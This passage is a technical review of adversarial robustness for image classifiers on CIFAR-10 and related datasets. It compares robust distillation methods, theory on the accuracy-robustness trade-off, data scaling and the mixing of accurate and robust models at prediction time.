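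A well-chosen robust teacher can also raise clean accuracy. With a WideResNet-34-20 teacher, Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, reached 85.78% clean and 52.69% AA accuracy. SAAD has no clean teacher and gives more weight to images on which the robust teacher is uncertain under attack. Its student's clean accuracy is 1.76 points higher than that of JD's student, and its robust accuracy is 0.80 points higher. Its clean accuracy is 2.42 points lower than that of the original B-MTARD student, but its AA accuracy is 5.25 points higher. These students come from different papers and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a clean teacher would also improve SAAD.

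### A fairer single-teacher baseline

The robust teacher can also supply the labels for an extra loss on clean images. SAAD-C, a variant of SAAD, adds such a loss and gives more weight to images on which the robust teacher remains confident under attack. Each image's weight is proportional to 1 − H/log C, where H is the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image and C is the number of classes. The next table gives Lee and Chung's averages over three runs with ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10.

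| Robust teacher | SAAD clean | SAAD AA | SAAD-C clean | SAAD-C AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 84.27 | 50.34 | 85.54 | 50.14 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 83.69 | 50.35 | 86.39 | 49.72 |

The clean loss raised clean accuracy by 1.27 and 2.70 points and lowered robustness by 0.20 and 0.63 points. Both trade-offs are better than the average for DD and JD, though IBD already had a small clean loss, so there was less to gain by changing its labels. The second SAAD-C student nearly matches balanced JD in clean accuracy and has 2.58 points more AA accuracy.

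The WideResNet-94-16 teacher has 93.68% clean accuracy, slightly more than MTARD's clean teacher, so a clean teacher like MTARD's would not label unmodified test images more accurately. Yet its SAAD-C student reached only 85.54% clean accuracy, which suggests that the teacher's errors are not the only limit on the student. The student's capacity and the adversarial loss may matter more.

A fair test of the clean teacher would start from a single-teacher method that already has a clean loss, with labels from the robust teacher, and compare it with a version that adds the clean teacher. Both versions should use the same regularisation, attack steps and rule for choosing which snapshot to keep. The test should then vary the loss weight until the two versions' clean accuracies overlap. IBD's sweep from 0.85 to 0.95 was too narrow for this.

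Such a test would also need several robust teachers, each used with and without the clean one. If the clean teacher helped only when the robust teacher was a poor match for the student, changing the robust teacher might be the better remedy. Using held-out images to pick the best robust teacher separately for training with and without the clean teacher would show whether the clean teacher still helps when the robust teacher is well chosen.

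A comparison should also give each method the same training time. Training IBD took 260 minutes, and Takahashi and colleagues report that DD and JD took about 1.5 times as long, partly because their clean teacher is as large as the robust one. Three IBD students can be trained in the time needed for two DD students, which is enough to try two more loss weights or robust teachers.

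## Whether accuracy and robustness have to conflict

How much a clean teacher can help depends on why robust networks lose clean accuracy. If the task itself makes the drop unavoidable, no teacher can recover it. If the student is too small to fit both clean and attacked images, extra labels won't add capacity. A clean teacher is more likely to help if the student has seen too few images or if the training loss has the wrong optimum.

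Clean and robust accuracy could both in principle reach 100%, so their definitions alone don't create a conflict. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave an image unchanged. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, states this in terms of error rates.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where no classifier can have high accuracy of both kinds. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

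$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first feature usually equals the label. Each of the others is mostly noise, shifted towards the label by a small amount η, so it is nearly useless alone. But their average is very informative, because averaging d features divides the noise by √d.

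With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, while the first feature matches it only 95% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the average to −0.03y. The average's sign then matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The first feature still gives the right answer for 95% of inputs, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

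Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against this attacker. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95%, both accuracies can be equal.

The factor of 19 comes from attacked inputs that look the same as unmodified ones. Suppose an input has the label +1 and a correct first feature, and the attacker shifts its weak features to the values typical of −1. It then looks just like an unmodified input with the label −1 and a wrong first feature. A classifier can't distinguish the two, so it is right about the attacked input only when it is wrong about the unmodified one. The first feature is correct 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most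 19 points of robust accuracy.

In this task, a clean teacher would use the weak features and score almost 100% on clean inputs and 0% on attacked ones. A robust teacher would use only the first feature and score 95% on both. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives 97.5% clean and 47.5% robust accuracy, which is exactly the bound. So no student could achieve a better trade-off than a coin toss between its two teachers, whatever the balance of losses. More data wouldn't help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

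On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD does almost 17 points better than choosing at random between the normally trained network and the RSLAD student. So either CIFAR-10 differs from this task, or the RSLAD student is far less robust than a network could be on these images.

The attack also doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, as *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues for a version with one weak feature. The objection is stronger with 10,000 weak features. At a typical attacked input, the first feature favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour the opposite label by about 66 million to 1. Statistically, the input now belongs to the other class, as if the attacker had turned a cat into a dog. The usual limit of 8/255 on changes to pixel values in photographs is supposed to prevent that.

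### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether such overlaps occur in real images. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 attack can change each value by up to 0.031. The two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Classes in the other three datasets they measured were also far enough apart to avoid overlap, once they set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images.

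They then proved that separation makes an accurate and robust classifier possible. Suppose all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class of the possible image nearest to it. An image changed by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the classifier gives the right answer with or without the attack. If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all possible images, r could be 0.106, more than three times the attack limit.

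But building this classifier requires knowing every possible cat and dog image, and distances within a sample are weak evidence about all of them. A sample of 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with the numbers above, would easily pass the same test. Any two inputs with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the attack limit, yet no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions and their measurements concern samples. They also point out that the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' task isn't separated, because its normal distributions overlap everywhere, but measuring a sample can't reveal this overlap.

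The measurements show that the labelled images don't contradict one another, so a large enough network should be able to fit them robustly. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network nearly did so on the CIFAR-10 training images, with 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. On the test images, these fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. The network failed mostly on images it hadn't seen, so capacity wasn't its main limit. Small students may be different, since many can't fit even the training images robustly.

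Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a standard remedy for poor generalisation. Without any teacher, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and its PGD accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is very important. It mainly used networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, which allows a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy.

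### When there are too few training examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness can conflict even when a perfect classifier exists and every label is correct. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features.

A small example based on theirs shows how this happens. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), so its target is 1. An attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which never changes the target. The attacked training input is therefore (1, 1, 0), and its target is still 1. When several sets of weights fit the data, training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

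Ordinary training gives the weights (0, 0, 1). Training on the attacked input as well gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), because splitting the weight evenly keeps the sum of squares lowest. Suppose that, in the inputs the model will meet later, the features are uncorrelated with a mean of zero, and the second has nine times the variance of the first. The misplaced weight on the second feature then does a lot of damage:

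| Training | Weights | Mean squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |
| With the attacked input | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |

Training on the correctly labelled attacked example made the model robust but raised its clean error. With enough varied examples, the model would learn the true weights, and accuracy and robustness would no longer conflict.

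The last row shows the remedy, robust self-training (RST). RST trains a standard model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of new, unlabelled inputs. It then trains a robust model on both sets, with a clean loss and a robust loss on each. In the example, the second feature varies most across the new inputs, so putting weight on it would move the predictions furthest from the standard model's. RST therefore puts most of the weight on the first feature.

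Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the RST model's clean error is never higher than the standard model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The theorem requires noiseless labels, a linear model that can represent the true function, attacks that never change the right answer, unlimited unlabelled inputs, and training that satisfies the robustness condition exactly. None of these conditions holds for a ResNet-18, and Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would remove the conflict in practice.

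The evidence on data size is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could help clean accuracy when data were scarce, particularly on handwritten digits, and hurt it when there were more. Both could be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min, Chen and Karbasi in which the gap grows and then shrinks as data are added if the attack is weak, but persists even with infinite data if the attack is strong enough to change the true answer.

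### New images and reused ones

RST comes closest to a theoretical argument for MTARD's clean teacher, because it also takes labels for clean inputs from an accurate model that is not robust. The theorem shows that such labels can improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

But the theorem relies on new inputs, and MTARD's clean teacher labels the same 50,000 images the student already has true labels for. In the linear example, this wouldn't help, because the training input's first two features are zero. Every model in the table gives that input the same answer, so the standard model's label can't show which of the first two weights should be larger. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains RST's benefit similarly. In its example, a standard model learns the overall trend from a few labels and can then label points the training set doesn't cover.

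Soft labels from a deep teacher trained on clean images can still add some information on reused images, though probably not much until B-MTARD softens them. Random crops and flips also create slightly new images, but far fewer than a large unlabelled collection provides.

Yang and colleagues tested RST without unlabelled images, which reduces it to a weighted sum of a clean and a robust loss. At three settings of the weight, the CIFAR-10 networks had 83.87% to 85.11% clean accuracy and 41.75% to 39.58% PGD accuracy. All three had higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial training but were less robust, so without new images RST only traded robustness for clean accuracy. TRADES at one setting beat all three on both measures, with 85.55% clean and 46.63% PGD accuracy. This version of RST used true labels, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from soft labels.

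With 500,000 unlabelled images, Raghunathan and colleagues' results look very different. They report 20-step PGD accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 networks.

| CIFAR-10 method | Unlabelled images | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| RST with adversarial training | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
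| RST with TRADES | yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

RST raised clean accuracy by 4.5 to 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 7.7 to 12.7 points. The 12.7-point gain may be inflated, because the adversarial training figures it is measured against are the same as those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 and may come from a different training setup.

The row for robust consistency training helps to separate the effect of the labels from that of the images. This method uses the same unlabelled images without a standard model's labels, and only trains the network to give the same output before and after an attack. RST with TRADES beats it by more than six points on both measures, which suggests that the labels matter too. A robust teacher's labels on the same images might have worked nearly as well, though, and that comparison would directly test whether the labels need to come from a non-robust model.

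### A training loss with the wrong optimum

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the training loss. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each class for image x, and q(y|x) the model's output. Averaged over the data, the usual robust loss is

$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x),\, q(y|x')\right)$$

where x′ ranges over the images within the attack limit. The model has to reproduce the probabilities of the original image on every nearby image, even if the true probabilities differ there. Suppose a slightly blurred cat is truly 90% "cat" before a small change and 70% after it. A model that outputs exactly these true values still has a loss of 0.12. Minimising the loss would make the model too smooth. Pang and colleagues' alternative, SCORE, compares both distributions at the same image:

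$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x'),\, q(y|x')\right)$$

The true probabilities now have a loss of zero, so the most accurate model is also the most robust one.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for an attacked photograph, so this loss is hard to use directly. Pang and colleagues proved that, if a distance replaces the KL divergence, the old and new losses differ by at most a constant that depends only on the data. In practice they replaced KL with the squared error. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, this change and a limit on the size of the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%, averaged over five runs. The two versions used different learning rates, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, changing the loss function improved both accuracies, whereas adding a clean teacher to information bottleneck distillation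 usually reduced robustness.

MTARD's loss partly agrees with SCORE because it bases the target for an attacked image on that image, whereas RSLAD's bases it on the original. But MTARD's targets come from two different networks, while SCORE's all come from one distribution. MTARD's robust teacher was also trained with TRADES, which Pang and colleagues think makes models too smooth.

The new definition changes the training target but not how robust accuracy is measured, because Pang and colleagues assume that the correct class stays the same within the attack limit. They also accept that a trade-off will remain in practice as long as training data are limited.

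### What data and size have achieved on CIFAR-10

Since 2021, researchers have trained the most robust networks on images from generative models, some of which were trained only on the original training set. The next table shows how clean and robust accuracy both rose. Its two middle rows come from Pang and colleagues' comparison.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, MTARD's robust teacher | none | 84.91 | 53.08 |
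| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

A 2021 network scored 3.5 points higher on clean accuracy and 9.0 points higher on robust accuracy than a 2020 network with the same architecture, though it also trained for ten times as many epochs.

More data can also make the trade-off milder. Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with a million generated images and varied the TRADES penalty weight. Lowering the weight from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, while AA accuracy stayed at about 60.8%. Lowering it to 2 gave 89.28% clean and 60.13% AA accuracy. From 6 to 2, the networks lost 0.25 points of robust accuracy for each clean point gained, compared with 0.84 for B-MTARD relative to RSLAD. Pang's networks had no clean teacher but were much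 larger than a ResNet-18.

The last network in the table appears to be the best one from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

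N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, α and β are fitted constants, while B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the paper's best network needed.

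They also asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled this network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy under AutoAttack is also about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. An attack within the allowed limit can therefore change an image's true class, and for those images the conflict resembles the one in Tsipras and colleagues' task. This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument, since an altered image can look like another class while remaining far, in pixel values, from every known image of that class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues similarly that uncertainty in the labels limits guaranteed robustness, because a guarantee requires every image in the neighbourhood to be classified correctly.

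That limit is still well above current results. When Bunzel (2026) analysed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 entry was MeanSparse, another WideResNet-94-16, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% AA accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from a month earlier, still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, so the order depends on which entries a paper counts. Both networks are more accurate on clean images than MTARD's clean teacher (93.18%) and over 20 points more robust than its robust teacher.

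Small networks trained only on the original images have improved much less. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% AA accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training, a little below the 51.49% that Zi and colleagues' RSLAD student reached in 2021. The fast method takes less compute and needs no teacher, but the comparison suggests that most of the progress at the top of the leaderboard came from more data and larger networks.

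Even the most robust models are still less accurate on clean data than the best normally trained model. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best normally trained model reached 99.5%. That comparison mixes architectures, but the robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard were also less accurate than normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, by 7.6 points on average. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust and a non-robust classifier, was the entry closest to the best normally trained model, 4.27 points behind it.

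## Mixing the two models at prediction time instead

MixedNUTS comes close to the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network without training a student. It runs an accurate network and a robust one on every image and combines their outputs. MTARD starts from the same two kinds of network, so a mixture is the most direct alternative to it. A single number sets the mixture's balance between clean and robust accuracy and can be changed after training. One pair of networks therefore gives a curve of trade-offs, and a distilled student is a point above or below that curve.

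### Why a mixture can stay robust

The simplest mixture, which Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x) + \alpha\,T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)$$

Here α is the weight on the robust model. In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate model put 100% on a wrong class, which moves the average towards that class by 1 − α. The robust model has to make up for this with its margin m, the gap between its probability for the correct class and its next highest probability. The mixture is certain to stay correct if

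$$\alpha m \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

No margin can exceed 1, so the guarantee holds only if α is at least 0.5. It also requires mixing probabilities rather than logits, because logits have no upper limit and the accurate model's could outweigh any margin.

With α = 0.6, the required margin is 0.67. The next table gives invented cat, dog and truck percentages for three photographs of cats.

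| Photograph | Accurate model | Robust model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98 / 1 / 1 | 40 / 46 / 14 | 63 / 28 / 9 |
| Attacked, robust model confident | 1 / 99 / 0 | 85 / 10 / 5 | 51 / 46 / 3 |
| Attacked, robust model less confident | 1 / 99 / 0 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 42 / 52 / 6 |

The mixture corrects the robust model's mistake on the first photograph and resists the attack on the second, where the margin is 0.75. It misclassifies the third, where the margin is only 0.50, although the robust model alone gets it right. Mixing therefore improves clean accuracy but introduces errors on images like the third.

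The size of the trade-off depends on the robust model's confidence. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that the median gap between the model's top two classes was 0.93 when it was right under AutoAttack and 0.38 when it was wrong on clean images. At α = 0.6, more than half of its correct answers under attack are therefore safe, while most of its clean mistakes have a small enough gap that a confident accurate model has a good chance of correcting them. A mixture can do better than the random-choice floor because choosing between the models at random ignores this difference in confidence.

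### Changing the weight from image to image

The best α varies between images because the accurate model should get more weight on clean images and the robust model should get more on most attacked ones. Bai and colleagues proved that some function α(x) would make the mixture correct whenever either model is. But in the proof they choose α by checking which model gives the true label, so the proof doesn't show how to find the function for new images.

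Their practical version, adaptive smoothing, trains a third network to set α. This mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that takes internal features from both models, whose weights stay fixed. It learns from clean and attacked images, much like a detector of adversarial examples. It is based on a detector that earlier researchers had defeated by attacking it and the classifier together, so Bai and colleagues included attacks on the mixing network in its training. With their strongest CIFAR-10 models, they kept α between 0.96 and 1 at test time.

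The mixing network improved modestly on a constant α. In one CIFAR-10 test at 90% clean accuracy, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.6% with a constant α and 55.7% with the best mixing network.

However, PGD is a poor measure of these mixtures' robustness. The next table shows three mixing networks that combine the same two CIFAR-10 models, a normally trained ResNet-18 with 95.28% clean accuracy and a robust WideResNet-34-10 with 84.92% clean and 53.09% AA accuracy. The last column adds an attack designed to lower α.

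| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Clean | PGD | Adapted AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the mixing network's gradients | 92.05 | 56.63 | 39.85 |
| PGD with the mixing network's gradients | 92.07 | 57.09 | 39.70 |
| Parts of AutoAttack | 91.51 | 56.29 | 42.66 |

Even the third mixture is 13.6 points less accurate under the adapted AutoAttack than under PGD, a drop about twice as large as that of B-MTARD's ResNet-18 student between PGD and AutoAttack. Compared with the robust model alone, the mixture gains 6.59 points of clean accuracy and loses 10.43 points of robust accuracy.

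### Sharpening the robust model's confidence

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, dropped the mixing network and changed the robust model's logits instead. They first rescale the logits z of each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then apply

$$M(z) = s\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^p, \qquad u = \mathrm{Clamp}(z + c)$$

The clamp moves low values close to zero, and a power p above 1 enlarges the high values relative to the rest. Suppose the rescaled logits are 1.4, −0.6 and −0.8 for a confident answer, and 0.8, 0.6 and −1.4 for an unsure one. Without the clamp and power, the softmax gives margins of 0.69 and 0.09. If the clamp sets negative values to zero, with p = 4, s = 1 and c = 0, the margins become 0.94 and 0.10. At α = 0.55, the accurate model cannot change an answer whose margin is at least 0.82, so it can no longer change the confident answer but can still change the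 unsure one.

MixedNUTS also replaces the accurate model's probabilities with 100% for its top class. The mixture then outputs that class unless the transformed robust model gives its own top class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher. For CIFAR-10 the fitted α is 0.999, which puts this threshold at about 0.001. The accurate model therefore determines the output only when the transformed robust model gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. An attacker can force the mixture to use the accurate model's answer by bringing those probabilities close enough together, without making the robust model choose a wrong class.

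Fitting the settings takes little computation. Bai and colleagues attack the robust model once on 1,000 images and record its margins. They then try 512 combinations of s, p and c. For each combination, they set α so that 98.5% of the correct answers under attack stay above the threshold, or 99% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They keep the combination that leaves the fewest mistakes on clean images above the threshold. For CIFAR-100, the attack took about an hour on one graphics processor and the search took seconds.

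### Results with the strongest available models

For their main results, both groups started from leading robust networks and from accurate networks pretrained on large image collections. The accurate networks have 98.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 91.38% on CIFAR-100 and 86.18% on ImageNet, but their accuracy under AutoAttack is 0%.

| Mixture | Robust model clean | Robust model AA | Mixture clean | Mixture AA | AA points lost per clean point gained |
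|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 95.23 | 68.06 | 1.33 |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 95.19 | 69.71 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 85.21 | 38.72 | 0.40 |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 83.08 | 41.80 | 0.11 |
| MixedNUTS, ImageNet | 78.92 | 59.56 | 81.48 | 58.50 | 0.41 |

MixedNUTS had its best result on CIFAR-100, where it gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. The logit transformation helped. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a plain mixture scored 77.6% clean and 39.9% under attack, while MixedNUTS scored 82.8% and 41.6%. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were already so accurate on clean images that the standard model had fewer errors to correct.

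These figures depend on using an attack suited to the mixture. If the mixture uses only the accurate model's top class, the attacker has no usable gradient from that model, because a tiny change to an image rarely changes the top class. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes this problem in a network that combines an accurate classifier with a more robust one based on distances. The network appeared robust because its reliance on the accurate classifier's top class masked the gradients.

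To attack MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues used gradients from a second mixture, which uses the accurate model's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypasses the logit transformation. Without the bypass, MixedNUTS would have scored 42.97% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than its own robust model, and the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found 12 images that the other attacks had missed. With the bypass, accuracy fell to 41.80% and the gradient-free attack found nothing more. This is good evidence against hidden gradients, although the same people designed both the defence and the attack. Standard attacks can miss a lot. For example, an adapted attack reduced the accuracy of SODEF, one of the paper's baseline defences, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

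There is less independent evidence. According to the adaptive smoothing paper, results from OODRobustBench, a benchmark that tests models on kinds of attack they weren't trained against, confirmed that a mixture improved both clean accuracy and robustness to such attacks. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) extends the idea to models that route each input to specialised subnetworks. Its method keeps α between 0.5 and 1 and trains the accurate and robust models together to enlarge the robust one's margin. Training them together gives up one advantage of mixing, which is that it works with models that are already trained.

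### The closest comparisons with distillation

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 7.0 points more clean accuracy and 22.3 points more AA accuracy than B-MTARD's ResNet-18, but almost none of this lead comes from mixing. The robust model in MixedNUTS already leads B-MTARD by 5.1 and 23.6 points on its own. It is a far larger network, and the accurate model it is mixed with was trained on a large external image dataset. MTARD's student and teachers are smaller and come from an earlier generation.

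Adaptive smoothing's smaller CIFAR-10 pair is a much better match for MTARD's teachers. Its robust model is within 0.01 points of MTARD's robust teacher in both clean and robust accuracy and has the same architecture and training method, so the two are probably the same network. Its accurate model has 2.1 points more clean accuracy than MTARD's clean teacher.

The best mixture of this pair has higher clean accuracy than B-MTARD's student (91.51% against 88.20%) but lower accuracy under the adapted AutoAttack (42.66% against 47.44%). Tossing a coin to choose between the mixture and its robust model would match the student's clean accuracy and guarantee about 47.9% robust accuracy. The two approaches are therefore roughly equal in accuracy, but the student is a single ResNet-18, while the mixture needs a ResNet-18, a WideResNet-34-10 and a mixing network. Bai and colleagues report only one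 balance between clean and robust accuracy for each way of training the mixing network on this pair, so a mixture with a different balance might beat the coin toss.

The adaptive smoothing paper also plots a fixed mixture beside the model that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained with soft labels from a normal and a robust teacher. The trade-offs look similar under 20-step PGD, but the result for the trained model is taken from the paper that introduced it.

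Both mixing papers also report curves well above that of TRADES, which they plot using WideResNet-34-10 networks with penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6. B-MTARD's clean accuracy falls between those of the last two networks, where neither paper reports a TRADES result. At a weight of 1, the TRADES network in Cui and colleagues' comparison had 88.64% clean and 48.11% AA accuracy. The coin toss would guarantee only 47.2% AA accuracy at that clean accuracy, so a single retrained network may do as well as a mixture in this range.

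### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of an accurate and a robust network would give a single network with an adjustable balance between the two, with no extra computation per prediction. Bai and colleagues point out that such methods generally require the same architecture and the same starting weights, which rules out averaging MTARD's two teachers. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) argues that normal and adversarial training also lead to different distributions of weights, even from similar starting points. That could make a simple average work badly, but measuring how badly would require a curve of clean and AA accuracy for averaged networks, which the MixedNUTS paper doesn't include.

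### Two models at every prediction

How much computation mixing adds depends on which model would otherwise be used. For someone who already runs a very large robust network, adding an accurate one can take fairly little extra computation. MixedNUTS needs 25% more computation per image than its robust model alone on CIFAR-10, and twice as much on ImageNet, where the two networks are about the same size.

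Mixing two models takes much more computing resources than running a small student. MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10, about 45 times as many as a ResNet-18. The smaller adaptive smoothing pair has about five times as many, not counting the mixing network.

Bai and colleagues object that two-teacher distillation is time-consuming, but its training cost is paid only once. Each MTARD training step needs about 24 forward or backward passes through the student per image, including the attack, plus one pass through each teacher. Over 300 epochs of 50,000 images, and with a clean teacher about as costly as the student, that comes to roughly

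$$15\text{ million} \times (25 + k)$$

student passes, where k is the cost of one pass through the robust teacher relative to the student. A fixed mixture of the teachers costs k more student passes per prediction than the student does. If k is 10, the student becomes cheaper after about 50 million predictions. A busy image service would reach that number quickly, while a research group might never do so. The student also fits on devices that can't hold both teachers.

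The mixture is easier to adjust than a distilled student. Developers can change α or replace either network in an afternoon, but they have to retrain a student for each new balance.

### A matched test

A fair test would build the mixtures from MTARD's CIFAR-10 teachers, without extra images, and compare them with ResNet-18 students distilled from the same pair. It should include a plain average and MixedNUTS, each at about ten mixing weights, and B-MTARD students trained at several loss weights. The snapshots and MixedNUTS's logit transformation should be chosen using held-out training images, and every model should be evaluated with AutoAttack, adapted for the mixtures as described above.

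Estimating the mixture's curve in advance takes little compute. A single attack that minimises the robust teacher's margin on each image is enough to find, for every α, how many correct answers keep a margin above (1 − α)/α. If the students lay on or above the mixtures' curve, distillation would have compressed both teachers into a small network without losing accuracy. If they lay below it, the vertical gap would be the robust accuracy lost by using the smaller network.

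A second comparison should use equal compute per prediction. It would compare a mixture of a normally trained ResNet-18 and an RSLAD ResNet-18 with a B-MTARD student twice the size of either. If the mixture performed better, the normally trained model would be more useful at prediction time than as a teacher.
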